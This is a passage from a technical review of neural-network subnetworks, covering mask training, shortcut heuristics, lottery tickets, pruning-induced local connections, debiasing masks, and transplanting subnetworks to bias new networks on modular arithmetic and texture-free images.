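Csordás and colleagues describe networks as failing to learn compositional solutions, while Lepori and colleagues find evidence of compositional structure. Both conclusions can hold because they concern different properties. The ablation test for "inside" and "touching" is for specialisation, which Csordás and colleagues also found when they compared addition with multiplication. They didn't find reuse, which the odd-one-out puzzles don't test. A network could check "inside" and "touching" with separate weights and still need a second copy of the "inside" check for shapes that arrive through a different input. Csordás and colleagues themselves note that a compositional solution may fail to reuse its modules.

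The two groups also divided their tasks differently. For SCAN, Csordás and colleagues trained masks on subsets of the commands. Lepori and colleagues point out that this doesn't search for a subroutine such as "repeat", which would turn "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". Finding one and testing it on every verb would connect the two lines of work. Without that test, the results of Lepori and colleagues don't show that networks with separate subroutines handle new combinations any better, and they leave that question open.

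### Shortcuts at the core

Language models can often get the right answer by a shortcut. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) trained a BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such a model can do well on ordinary examples by answering "yes" whenever the sentences share many words. The HANS test set contains pairs on which this shortcut fails, such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor".

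The researchers masked whole attention heads and MLPs, and ran twelve searches at each level of sparsity. With half of these parts removed, every subnetwork's accuracy on ordinary examples was within about 3 percentage points of the full model's, but accuracy on the trick pairs varied widely. One subnetwork was right on 41.4% of the pairs that swap subject and object, but on only 18.0% of pairs like "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Another was right on 19.5% of the first kind and 50.2% of the second. With 70% of the parts removed, accuracy on ordinary examples was still 74–76%, but the subnetworks failed almost completely on the trick pairs.

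In the model that Bhaskar and colleagues studied, the general solution apparently builds on the shortcut's features by adding more attention heads, so deleting the shortcut wouldn't make the model more reliable. The same nine heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that relied entirely on the shortcut, whereas twelve random masks would almost never share even one head. Four of the nine attend to words that appear in both sentences, as a word-overlap shortcut requires. The nine were already present before the model could handle any trick pairs, yet ablating them from the finished model sharply reduced its accuracy on those pairs. These findings don't fit the idea that the model contains two rival subnetworks, one for the shortcut and one for the real task, one of which eventually dominates as training continues. Researchers have used that idea to explain "grokking", in which a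 small network memorises its training examples and much later suddenly generalises.

They also report that the smallest subnetwork that could match the full model on trick pairs grew as the model learned to handle them, whereas in grokking it shrinks. Some growth was inevitable, because the full model got almost none of these pairs right early in training, so a subnetwork using any shortcut could match it. The shared heads and the effects of ablating them are stronger evidence against competing subnetworks than this growth is.

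### A subnetwork that outperforms its network

Kumon and Yanaka asked in 2025 whether a transformer that fails on new combinations contains a part that succeeds. Their training sentences attached phrases such as "on the table" only to direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". The test sentences attached such phrases to indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". Using a mask to isolate part of the network raised accuracy on the test sentences from 47.0% to 91.4% in translation, and from 55.3% to 91.2% in turning sentences into logical formulas.

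To find out how the subnetwork did this, they erased grammatical information from its internal signals, changing them so that no linear classifier could recover a chosen property. When they erased all information about which words form a phrase, accuracy fell almost to zero. When they erased only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects, which a rule-based solution would need for all of these sentences, accuracy fell much less. The subnetwork therefore relied partly on grammar and partly on some other method. In translation, this other method appeared early in training and then changed little, while the part that depended on grammar continued to improve.

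What the full network had learned is less clear, because the mask was trained on half of the new sentences. For phrases attached to subjects, the full network translated 0% correctly and the subnetwork 57.0%. The full network may already have had the ability, with other weights suppressing it, or training the mask may have built it from useful pieces. Kumon and Yanaka cite earlier evidence that masks learn little by themselves, but a control with an untrained network on their own task would have been more convincing. Erasing information about direct objects improved the subnetwork's accuracy on these sentences, which suggests that patterns learned from the training data had interfered.

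### When tasks share almost everything

The most extreme case of sharing is in a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards a chosen species, such as a crab or an octopus. The network has one input per species, which is 1 when that species is the target and 0 otherwise. In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) trained one mask per species to preserve the network's estimates of how much reward each action would bring. Of the weights that at least one mask kept, 98.2% were in all the masks and 1.45% were specific to one task. About 85% of these specific weights led out of the species inputs. A simpler grid world gave similar figures.

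Liu and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the species inputs to tell its tasks apart. This is probably true, but the 85% is weak evidence for it. When the target is a crab, the octopus input is always 0, so the weights from that input have no effect and the size penalty removes them. Much of the same pattern would appear in any network with such inputs. Ablating those weights in the full network would be a better test, which Liu and colleagues leave for future work. Their masks also removed only a third of the weights, so a stronger penalty might have revealed more specialisation. In addition, the full network had not learned to navigate especially well.

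Even so, the result is consistent with the view of Csordás and colleagues that sharing depends more on common inputs and outputs than on how similar the functions are.

| Experiment | Inputs and outputs | Functions | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and multiplication | Same | Different | Mostly in the outer layers |
| Two additions | Separate | Same | Little |
| Two additions, with copied outer weights | Separate, but alike to the hidden layers | Same | Almost complete in the hidden layers |
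| Underwater navigation | Same, apart from the species inputs | Nearly the same | Almost complete |

### What fine-tuning changes

A related question is how much of a network has to change when it is fine-tuned for a new speciality. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on school mathematics, general knowledge or biomedical questions. Asiaee then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same input and copied the outputs of selected heads and MLPs from the fine-tuned model into the original, rather than training a mask. Asiaee measured how much of the fine-tuned model's improvement in predicting the reference answers this recovered.

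| Subject | Recovered with 5 of 408 parts | Recovered with 16 parts | Share of the improvement due to the end-of-answer marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 34% | 69% | 6% |
| General knowledge | 93% | 98% | 89% |
| Biomedical questions | 103% | 102% | 60–63% |

In two of the subjects, most of the improvement came from learning to stop after a short answer. The fine-tuned model was no better than chance on general knowledge, and it answered "yes" to 99.7% of the biomedical questions. Five parts appear to account for nearly all of the specialisation in those two subjects. In mathematics, where stopping accounted for little of the improvement, the change was spread over many more parts. The results are therefore better evidence of where a model stores an answer format than of where it stores expertise.

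Copying outputs from the fine-tuned model into the original can also make a change look more concentrated than it is. Suppose one part outputs u and a later part outputs 3u. Fine-tuning changes only the earlier part, raising u from 1 to 2. Copying the later part's new output of 6 into the original model recovers the whole effect, even though the later part's weights never changed.

Asiaee tested whether the selected parts were good places to train by comparing small adapters in the blocks with the highest-scoring attention heads to adapters in other blocks, with the same number of trainable weights. On general knowledge and biomedical questions, the selected blocks had the lowest average loss, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. On mathematics, the selected blocks had a higher loss than randomly chosen blocks (1.310 against 1.278), and adapters spread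 over every block had the lowest, at 1.227. The selection left out the MLPs, which were often the most important parts, so a better choice of blocks might help.

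## Biases that lie in the pattern of connections

Copying a subnetwork into a new network transfers both its pattern of connections and its trained weights, and either could affect what the new network learns. To find out how much the pattern contributes, researchers keep the mask and discard the trained weights.

In a very small learner, the mask alone can decide the outcome. For example, removing b from w·x + b leaves a learner that can only double its input. In larger networks, a mask usually allows many solutions, and the starting weights help determine which one training reaches.

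### Winning tickets

By 2018, engineers could remove over 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, but the sparse networks that remained were hard to train from a new random start. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that they trained well from their original starting weights. The procedure, iterative magnitude pruning, has five steps:

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy.
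2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest of the remaining weights, for example the smallest 20%.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is sparse enough.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.9 and ends training at 0.1, while another starts at 0.3 and ends at 1.2. The procedure removes the first and resets the second to 0.3. The next round starts without any trained values, but the mask still reflects which weights became large in training.

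If each round of pruning keeps 80% of the remaining weights, n rounds leave 0.8ⁿ of the original weights, so ten rounds leave about 10.7%. Removing 89.3% at once would give the same sparsity, but Frankle and Carbin found that repeated pruning produced networks that learned faster and stayed accurate at smaller sizes.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that can be trained alone from its original starting weights to match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. In a digit recogniser with 266,000 weights, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Tickets lost their advantage over the full network only when 3.6% of the weights remained.

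To test how much of this came from the mask, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but drew new random starting weights. With 21% of the weights left, the original ticket reached its lowest loss 2.51 times faster than the redrawn one and was half a percentage point more accurate. They concluded that structure alone can't explain a ticket's success, but it may still help. In two small convolutional networks, moderately pruned tickets kept or improved their accuracy with new starting weights.

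Arora and Teuscher explain that in deeper networks, iterative pruning finds winning tickets only if it resets the weights to values from slightly after the start of training, rather than to their original values. Their experiments used values from 7.5 epochs in. By then, training has fitted the weights to the data somewhat, so the success of these tickets is weaker evidence about the effect of the mask alone.

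Sun, Shao and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Sparse Sharing Architectures for Multiple Tasks*, used iterative pruning to give each of three language tasks its own mask over one network. They expected each mask to carry some of the bias its task needs. Trained separately, the subnetworks beat full networks by only 0.02 to 0.22 points. Training them together, with shared weights where their masks overlapped, gave gains of 0.47, 0.99 and 1.63 points on one dataset. Sharing every weight instead lowered the score for recognising names by 0.68 points. The masks therefore seem to have been most useful for deciding which tasks should share which weights.

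*Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts* (2019) reports that tickets don't completely overfit to the data distribution that produced them, and still generalise to some extent when it changes.

### Local connections from pruning

Some masks have a recognisable structure. Convolutional networks build in two assumptions about images: each unit receives input from only a small patch, and the same weights apply at every position. A fully connected network makes neither assumption, because every unit in its first hidden layer receives every pixel and has its own weights. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, found that iterative pruning can recover much of the first assumption and hints of the second.

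They trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on almost 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Each image had 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 inputs. In each round, they removed 30% of the remaining weights in each hidden layer and reset the rest to the values they had after 1,000 training steps. They didn't train on shifted copies of the images, because those copies might have taught the network to treat all positions alike.

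Accuracy rose from under 9% to over 12% by the time 99% of the weights were gone. This is poor for image classification, though far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. At that sparsity, first-layer units had an average of about 31 inputs, but some had many more, and removing these units lowered accuracy the most.

Pellegrini and Biroli measured how close together a unit's inputs were by recording the displacement between every pair of pixels connected to the same unit. For example, pixels at (10, 10) and (11, 12) have a displacement of (1, 2). Random masks would spread the displacements widely, but in the pruned network most were short. Many units received a small patch or a short line of pixels, often with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, as in an edge detector. Similar patterns appeared in different parts of the image. But the network only partly resembled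 a convolutional one, because pruning can't make two units use identical weights.

A fully connected network receives the pixels as a list, with no information about which ones are neighbours, so the local connections must have come from what it learned. When Pellegrini and Biroli reduced the training data, pruning improved accuracy less. With the smallest datasets, it didn't help at all, and the masks looked much like random ones. The researchers suggest that with little data, random variation in the weights hides the useful pattern.

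The labels also mattered. The researchers combined the 1,000 classes into ten groups, either by meaning (dogs or devices, for example) or arbitrarily by class number. The network reached over 36% accuracy on the meaningful groups and at most 13% on the arbitrary ones. Pruning improved accuracy and produced local connections only for the meaningful groups, even though both groupings used the same images.

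These experiments show that a mask can take on a recognisable architectural bias. They are less informative about how much the mask helps without its matching weights, because pruning reset those weights to their values from early in training. Pellegrini and Biroli acknowledge that even the weights' initial values are correlated with the mask.

### Why the connections become local

Iterative pruning selects weights only by their size, so it is not obvious why it should tend to keep those that connect to neighbouring pixels. Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* that the cause is the non-Gaussian statistics of natural images. A Gaussian distribution is fully described by the average of each pixel and the covariance of each pair. Sharp edges also involve relationships among three or more pixels, which these averages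 and covariances can't capture.

They measure how far a unit's input sum λ is from Gaussian by its kurtosis:

kurt(λ) = E[(λ − μ)⁴] / (E[(λ − μ)²])²,

where μ is the average of λ and E denotes an average over images. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose an edge detector's sum is 0 for 90% of images, 1 for 5% and −1 for 5%. Its average is 0, and the averages of its square and fourth power are both 0.1, so its kurtosis is 0.1/0.01 = 10. By contrast, a unit that adds many pixels with random weights has a nearly Gaussian sum.

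Redman and colleagues hypothesise that each round of pruning removes the weights whose absence most increases this departure from a Gaussian. The next round of training then starts from connections that are more local, which strengthens the effect.

They first tested whether non-Gaussian statistics are necessary for local connections to form, using artificial images with the same averages and covariances as the originals but no higher-order structure. Neighbouring pixels were still correlated, but sharp edges were gone. After ten rounds of pruning on these images, the masks had no obvious local structure, so correlation between neighbours isn't enough to produce local connections. But the artificial images may also have been harder to classify, and the experiment with arbitrary groups had already shown that local connections can disappear when a network learns its task poorly.

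Next, they compared pruning methods on the original images. Kurtosis rose in almost every round of iterative pruning. It rose less when they removed the same number of weights in a single cut, and the resulting masks were noisier and less local. Random pruning didn't increase kurtosis significantly, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the rise. The difference in kurtosis between iterative and single-cut pruning also appeared at a lower sparsity than the difference in locality, as expected if kurtosis is part of the cause of locality.

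Finally, they calculated how removing each weight would change its unit's kurtosis. For a unit whose kurtosis is above 3, the score is

(kurtosis without the weight − kurtosis with it) / kurtosis with it.

If removing a weight raises kurtosis from 4.0 to 4.2, its score is 0.05. On average, the weights removed in each round had positive scores just before their removal, while those to be removed in later rounds still had negative scores. For example, the average score of the weights removed in round eight was negative until round seven was complete, then became positive.

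This close match in timing supports the hypothesis but is still a correlation. Pruning directly by this score would be a stronger test, and Redman and colleagues suggest using the score to design new pruning methods. They acknowledge that they can't check whether each round removes the best possible set of weights, because there are too many sets. Another difficulty is that an earlier analysis of a simpler network found that local connections required inputs with kurtosis below 3, whereas in Redman and colleagues' network they emerged with internal kurtosis above 3.

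### Subnetworks that ignore a shortcut

Local connections are a helpful bias for images in general. A mask might also correct a network's reliance on a specific misleading feature. For example, if most 7s in the training images are red and most 4s are green, a network can learn to rely on colour and then fail on test images where colour and digit are unrelated. Doing well despite such a change between training and test data is called out-of-distribution generalisation.

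*Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* (Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) reports that even networks that rely on a shortcut contain subnetworks that don't. (This is a different group from the Zhang, Lepori and Pavlick who transplanted subnetworks.) The paper also proposes a "functional" lottery ticket hypothesis, that a full network contains a subnetwork that can generalise better than the full network does. Its method trains the full network, searches for a mask, and retrains the subnetwork from its original starting weights.

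The result of a mask search depends heavily on the data used. In their demonstration on coloured digits, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues searched with data distributed like the test images, in which colour was no longer a reliable guide, so their examples showed which feature to ignore. This is evidence that a suitable subnetwork exists, but someone with only the biased training data couldn't find it this way.

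Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, explain why the search is harder with biased data. They analyse a classifier with one reliable feature, which always matches the label, and many unreliable ones, which match it with probability p in training but only half the time in testing. In a small example, there are two unreliable features with p = 0.9, and all three frozen weights are 1. Each feature is 1 or −1, and the classifier outputs the sign of their sum.

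| Weights kept | Training loss | Test loss | Test errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable feature only | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0% |
| All three | 0.11 | 0.50 | 25% |

The loss here is the usual classification loss, which also rewards confidence. On the training data, the unreliable features usually agree with the reliable one and make the total larger, so mask training keeps them unless the size penalty is strong. At test time, they together outweigh the reliable feature a quarter of the time.

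Park and colleagues prove that the gap between their bounds on training and test error disappears if a share φ = 1 − 1/(2p) of the training data consists of counterexamples, in which the unreliable features all point the wrong way. For p = 0.9, that share is 44%. Since real datasets rarely contain so many counterexamples, they train a second network to exaggerate the shortcut, treat the examples it gets wrong as likely counterexamples, and give these more weight. When 99.5% of the training images fitted the shortcut, their full method reached 93.41% accuracy on coloured digits, compared with 86.74% for the next-best method.

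Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, also extracted subnetworks that avoid a shortcut, without changing the trained weights. They report that the resulting architecture cannot learn that bias, which would be direct evidence that a pattern of connections can rule out a solution by itself. But the search again used an unbiased version of the data.

De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, removed this requirement. They trained masks over whole units and filters using only the biased training set, but with labels showing which shortcut feature each image had. With ten classes and 99% of images fitting the shortcut, their loss gives each counterexample a weight of 90 and every other image a weight of 0.101. The counterexamples therefore make up 90% of the total weight, as they would if colour and digit were unrelated. They also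 penalise the subnetwork for retaining information about the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test images, without further training of the weights.

| Images | Share fitting the shortcut | Full network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 99% | 88.9% | 95.7% |
| | 99.7% | 66.1% | 88.3% |
| Photographs with added corruption | 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% |
| | 98% | 33.4% | 42.8% |
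| | 99% | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| | 99.5% | 22.0% | 21.9% |

Later work supports the 2021 claim for some datasets but not for the most heavily biased photographs. Digits with two separate colour shortcuts were also difficult. Average accuracy rose only from 58.2% to 60.3%, and it was still 7.7% where both colours were misleading. Reweighting produced most of the success on ordinary coloured digits. In a comparison that used unbiased images to choose the best mask, reweighting raised accuracy from 91.9% to 96.0%, while the penalty on shortcut information made little difference.

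Labels for the shortcut aren't always necessary. De Moura Matos and colleagues worked with photographs of faces in which hair colour was correlated with gender, and guessed the labels from the predictions of a briefly trained network. The subnetwork reached 87.5%, compared with 76.5% for the full network.

Training the mask may have created part of the improvement, though masks over whole units leave less room for this. The subnetwork may also be limited by having to use features the full network learned. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* argues that the 2021 method, which prunes after training, can discard reliable features when unreliable ones mislead the search. Its own method limits the network's size throughout training.

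### Biases carried by the starting weights

A network can also acquire a new bias while keeping all its connections. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, tested whether suitable starting weights could make very different architectures learn alike. They found these weights by meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it will learn the next one quickly. For each task, the network takes one step

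θ′ = θ − α ⊙ (gradient of the training loss),

and meta-learning then adjusts θ and α to reduce the loss of θ′ on new examples from the same task. Here θ is the list of starting weights and α gives each weight its own step size.

In one experiment, the networks saw pictures of objects that varied in four features, such as colour and size, and had to learn a rule such as "red and small". The table compares 200 training steps from a random start with one step from a meta-learned start.

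| Network | 5 examples, random start | 5 examples, learned start | 15 examples, random start | 15 examples, learned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 63.5% | 82.3% | 85.9% | 95.5% |
| Convolutional | 71.7% | 84.2% | 88.7% | 96.1% |
| Recurrent | 71.5% | 84.9% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Transformer | 71.6% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 96.4% |

With five examples, the gap between the best and worst architectures fell from 8.2 to 3.5 percentage points. With fifteen, it fell from 2.8 to 0.9, though gaps shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. These results show that different patterns of connections can support much the same bias. They don't completely isolate the effect of the starting weights, because meta-learning also chose the step sizes. A step size of zero would fix a weight at its starting value.

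The learned bias was also narrow. In another experiment, the networks were meta-trained to compute remainders after division by odd numbers, then tested on even divisors. Given 20 examples, the recurrent network's average squared error was 0.123 on odd divisors but 0.873 on even ones. All the architectures did badly on tasks far from their meta-training. Architecture still made some difference, since those that learned well from random initial weights also tended to benefit more from meta-learning.

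Meta-learned weights contain information from thousands of training tasks. In *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior*, Subramaniam, Katz and Cheung (2026) instead took a bias from a guide network whose random weights were never trained. They passed the same inputs through the guide and a target network with a different architecture, and adjusted the target until inputs that were similar inside the guide were also similar inside the target. They then discarded the guide and trained the target normally.

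These similarities matter because they determine how learning from one example affects another. If the final layer starts at zero, the first training step changes the network's output scores by

−η · K · G,

where η is the step size, K contains the similarity between each pair of examples, and G contains the slopes of the loss with respect to the scores. Suppose η = 0.1, two images have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 1 with itself. If only the first image contributes to the loss, with a slope of −1 for "dog", its "dog" score rises by 0.1 and the second image's by 0.08. A target with the same similarities as its guide would therefore take the same first step.

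Deeper guides improved shallow targets, and the deepest guides helped most. The largest gains were about four percentage points in image classification and four points of perplexity in language modelling. Guides no deeper than the target had little effect or did slight harm, so the alignment procedure itself doesn't explain the gains. Targets also improved when they were aligned using random noise as input, so this bias, unlike the one in the local masks, doesn't depend on the statistics of natural images.

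The target's connections stay the same, so whatever it gains from the guide must lie in its starting weights. Higher accuracy and lower perplexity don't show that the target now prefers a different solution, because the guide may only make training more efficient. Subramaniam and colleagues could test for a changed preference by training aligned and ordinary targets on an ambiguous example, such as the strings of a's and b's that fit both adding and doubling, and comparing the rules they learn.

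## Transplanting a subnetwork to bias a new network

Subtask Induction, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, copies a subnetwork that already performs part of a task into an otherwise random network, in the hope that the new network will learn a solution that uses it. The method keeps both the subnetwork's mask and its trained weights, unlike a winning ticket, which discards the trained weights. The transplant is a soft bias because the new network can still learn to ignore it, whereas removing b from w·x + b is a hard bias that training cannot undo.

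### From donor to recipient

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a donor on a task that should involve the wanted subtask.
2. Freeze the donor and train a mask on examples of the subtask alone, using continuous sparsification.
3. Create a recipient with the same architecture and random weights.
4. Wherever the mask has a 1, replace the recipient's weight with the donor's.
5. Freeze the copied weights and train the others on the new task.

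The last step looks for the new weights θ_new that minimise

L(m ⊙ θ_donor + (1 − m) ⊙ θ_new),

where L is the loss on the new task. Each masked weight comes from one list or the other, never from a mixture.

The four-weight network shows how a transplant can help. The donor has the weights (2, 3, 1, 1), and the mask (1, 0, 1, 0) isolates 2x₁. If the recipient's random weights are (0.4, −0.2, 0.7, 0.5), the transplant changes them to (2, −0.2, 1, 0.5), which compute 2x₁ − 0.1x₂. If the new task is to compute 2x₁ + 5x₂, the first term is already right, so training only has to change the second.

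A subnetwork that performs its subtask perfectly alone may perform it badly when transplanted into a larger network. The mask search tests the subnetwork with all the other maskable weights at zero, but in the recipient those weights start at random values and then change during training. Where they feed into the same units as the copied weights, they alter the signals the subnetwork works with.

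### An ambiguous arithmetic task

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on arithmetic modulo 7, in which the answer is the remainder after division by 7. The donor learned to compute a + ab, the mask isolated the subnetwork that computes ab, and the recipient had to learn a² + ab. Both tasks contain the product ab, so a recipient that starts with this subnetwork should have less to learn.

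The inputs a and b were whole numbers from 0 to 999. The networks received each number as a separate symbol with its own embedding, so nothing in the symbols showed that 10 follows 9 or that 3 and 10 leave the same remainder. A network therefore had to learn the remainder of each of the thousand numbers as well as the arithmetic.

The donors were small GPT-2-style transformers with 2 to 12 layers. They trained on 200,000 of the million possible pairs and answered at least 99.9% of new pairs correctly. The researchers then trained the masks on 50,000 examples of ab, which left subnetworks with 3.2% to 7.7% of the weights in the attention and MLP layers.

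To make the new task ambiguous, the researchers gave each recipient 1,000 examples in which both inputs were the same number. Several rules fit all of these examples but disagree when the inputs differ:

| Rule, modulo 7 | Inputs 3 and 3 | Inputs 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| a² + ab (correct) | 4 | 3 |
| 2a² | 4 | 4 |
| 2b² | 4 | 1 |
| a² + b² | 4 | 6 |

The rules 2ab and b² + ab also fit the examples. For the inputs 3 and 5, the first gives 2 and the second gives 5. Both use the product ab, so even a recipient network that always used its transplanted subnetwork couldn't identify the correct rule from these examples.

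The researchers therefore added between 10 and 10,000 disambiguating examples, random pairs labelled with the correct answers. A recipient with a stronger bias towards the correct rule should need fewer of them. They measured accuracy on other random pairs. A network that had learned any of the five wrong rules would score about 27%, because each agrees with the correct rule for 13 of the 49 combinations of remainders. A network that always output 0 would get the same score.

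### Results and controls

With 1,000 disambiguating examples, the recipients were almost perfectly accurate at every depth. Networks trained from scratch on the same data averaged 50.6%, and still weren't perfect with 10,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues also transplanted the whole donor, as well as random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each layer as the learned one.

| Copied from the donor | Copied weights | Result |
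|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 50.6% accuracy with 1,000 examples |
| Subnetwork for ab | Frozen | Near-perfect accuracy with 1,000 examples |
| Subnetwork for ab | Trained further | About the same as when frozen |
| Random subnetwork | Frozen | About six times as many examples needed for perfect accuracy |
| Random subnetwork | Trained further | About as good as the whole donor |
| Whole donor | Trained further | No better than the subnetwork for ab |

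The frozen subnetworks give the clearest evidence that the mask selected something useful. The recipient could use the ab weights as they were, while a random selection of the donor's weights helped much less. Once both sets of weights could train further, most of the difference disappeared, although the ab subnetwork still did slightly better. Much of the sixfold gap therefore came from freezing weights that the recipient needed to change. The researchers compare the random weights to a better initialisation.

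They obtained similar results when they transplanted the ab subnetwork into networks learning a³ + ab or a² + ab + b². They also isolated a subnetwork for a² from a donor trained on a² + b² and moved it to networks learning a² + ab or a² + ab + b². Although both formulas contain a², this transplant was less successful. It helped when there were few examples, but the benefit was smaller and varied more between runs, and the recipients never became perfect. The researchers suggest that the donor's internal structure may have suited the new tasks poorly because it never had to multiply its two inputs.

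They also transplanted a subnetwork they expected to be irrelevant, the one for a², into a network learning a³ + ab. The network still did better than one with a random start, though much worse than one given the subnetwork for ab. This is a weak control, because a³ is a · a², so the network could build on the transplant. A subnetwork for something that doesn't appear in the new task would be a better control.

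The experiment on a² − b² comes closest to steering a network between two solutions. The recipient network could square both inputs and subtract, or compute (a + b)(a − b). Transplanting a subnetwork for a² helped, and transplanting one for a + b helped more. But the reported accuracies don't show whether the two groups of recipients learned different methods.

The same problem affects the main experiment, because needing fewer examples isn't quite the same as preferring a rule. Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested preference directly by training networks on an ambiguous example and recording which rule they followed. Zhang and colleagues could similarly train recipients only on the identical pairs and count how often they answer 3, 4, 1, 6, 2 or 5 for inputs like 3 and 5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bias is too weak to remove the need for disambiguating examples. Ablating the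 copied weights in a trained recipient would also show whether it depends on them.

It is also uncertain whether the donor computed ab. Since a + ab = a(b + 1), it could have added one to b and then multiplied by a. Mask training might then have produced ab by removing the weights that add one. We would need to settle this to explain how the donor works, but not to transplant the subnetwork, which could be useful in a recipient even if mask training created it.

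### Did the embeddings come too?

The masks left out the embeddings. NeuroSurgeon, the toolkit used in the experiments, can mask only linear and convolutional layers. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the recipients received the donor's embeddings or new random ones. This matters because the donor's embeddings probably encode each number's remainder, and learning a thousand remainders from a few thousand examples is a large part of the task.

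The reported accuracy suggests that the recipients did receive them. Suppose a recipient starts with random embeddings, and the only example containing some number pairs it with itself and gives the answer 2a². This answer is 4 whether the number's remainder is 3 or 4, so the recipient can't learn from this example which remainder is right. But when b is 5, the correct answer is 3 if the remainder is 3, and 1 if it is 4.

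With 1,000 disambiguating examples, about 13.5% of the numbers appear in none of them, and about a quarter of all test pairs contain at least one such number. In 36 of every 49 of those pairs, neither input is divisible by 7, so a recipient without the donor's embeddings can only guess between two answers. Its average accuracy could be no higher than about 91%, which is too low to call "near-perfect". The copied attention and MLP weights can't supply the missing remainders, because they store information about a particular number only in combination with its embedding. Based on the published description of the data, the embeddings very likely came from the donor.

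If so, the number embeddings made up most of the transplant. They have 128,000 entries in total, 128 for each number. By the published dimensions, the subnetworks had about 30,000 weights in the two-layer network and 75,000 in the twelve-layer one.

Transformers can also learn arithmetic largely through their embeddings. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze all the middle layers of two-layer transformers at their random starting weights and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. The networks learned to add modulo 199 with 100% accuracy on new pairs. The numbers' embeddings formed circles, as they often do in fully trained networks. Training only the output layer gave 0.4% accuracy on new pairs.

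These networks represented each position in the text with 1,024 numbers, and the same method reached only 1.3% when they used 16 numbers. The networks of Zhang and colleagues used 128, so random layers may have been less useful in them. Still, copied embeddings could account for much of the difference between the recipients and networks trained from scratch.

If both kinds of recipient received the same embeddings, the comparison with random subnetworks is a more reliable measure of what the ab weights contributed than the comparison with the 50.6% for networks trained from scratch. The experiment lacks a control in which the recipient receives only the donor's embeddings.

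### Photographs without texture

Image recognition can't be broken into exactly defined subtasks the way arithmetic can, so Zhang and colleagues defined a subtask for image classifiers by altering the data. Convolutional networks tend to recognise objects by local texture, such as fur or wrinkled skin, whereas people rely mostly on shape. The researchers wanted a new network to rely mostly on shape too.

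They created Mean-pooled ImageNet, a set of photographs with most of the texture removed. A model called Segment Anything divides each photograph into regions, such as an animal, a tree and the sky, and every pixel then takes the average colour of its region. An elephant becomes a few flat patches with the right outline and roughly the right colour, so a network could classify some images correctly by colour as well as shape.

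The experiments used two classifiers pretrained on ordinary photographs: ResNet18, a convolutional network, and ViT-base, a transformer. With a new final layer for 16 classes, ResNet18 was 95.4% accurate on ordinary photographs but only 36.8% on mean-pooled ones. ViT-base fell from 97.1% to 57.3%. The researchers then trained masks for these networks using 13,900 mean-pooled images. As a control, they also trained masks for untrained networks with the same designs.

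| Network | Weights kept | Full pretrained network | Its subnetwork | Subnetwork of an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 14.9% | 36.8% | 73.8% | About 35% |
| ViT-base | 14.6% | 57.3% | 76.1% | About 35% |

Guessing would give about 6% accuracy, so mask training can build a modest classifier from random weights. Subnetworks from the pretrained networks did about 40 percentage points better, which shows that the masks used something learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the pretrained networks already contained subtasks that rely on shape. But the ResNet18 subnetwork was twice as accurate as the full network, so mask training may have created part of the ability.

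The researchers copied each subnetwork into a random network and trained the remaining weights on 213,000 ordinary photographs. The table compares the resulting networks with networks trained from scratch on the same photographs and with two versions of the pretrained networks: one in which only the final layer was new, and one that they trained further, as a whole, on the 213,000 photographs and 15,400 mean-pooled images.

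| Network | Training | Ordinary photographs | Mean-pooled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Subtask Induction | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| | From scratch | 68.9% | 24.7% |
| | Pretrained, new final layer | 95.4% | 36.8% |
| | Pretrained, further training on both kinds of image | 91.9% | 38.3% |
| ViT-base | Subtask Induction | 83.4% | 66.0% |
| | From scratch | 58.4% | 23.4% |
| | Pretrained, new final layer | 97.1% | 57.3% |
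| | Pretrained, further training on both kinds of image | 84.3% | 35.1% |

Both recipient networks beat every alternative on mean-pooled images, even though their new weights were trained without any. They also learned ordinary photographs better than networks trained from scratch. The benefit was clearest for classes with prominent texture, such as bears, cats, dogs and elephants. Bicycles remained difficult, perhaps because averaging the colours hides the thin frame.

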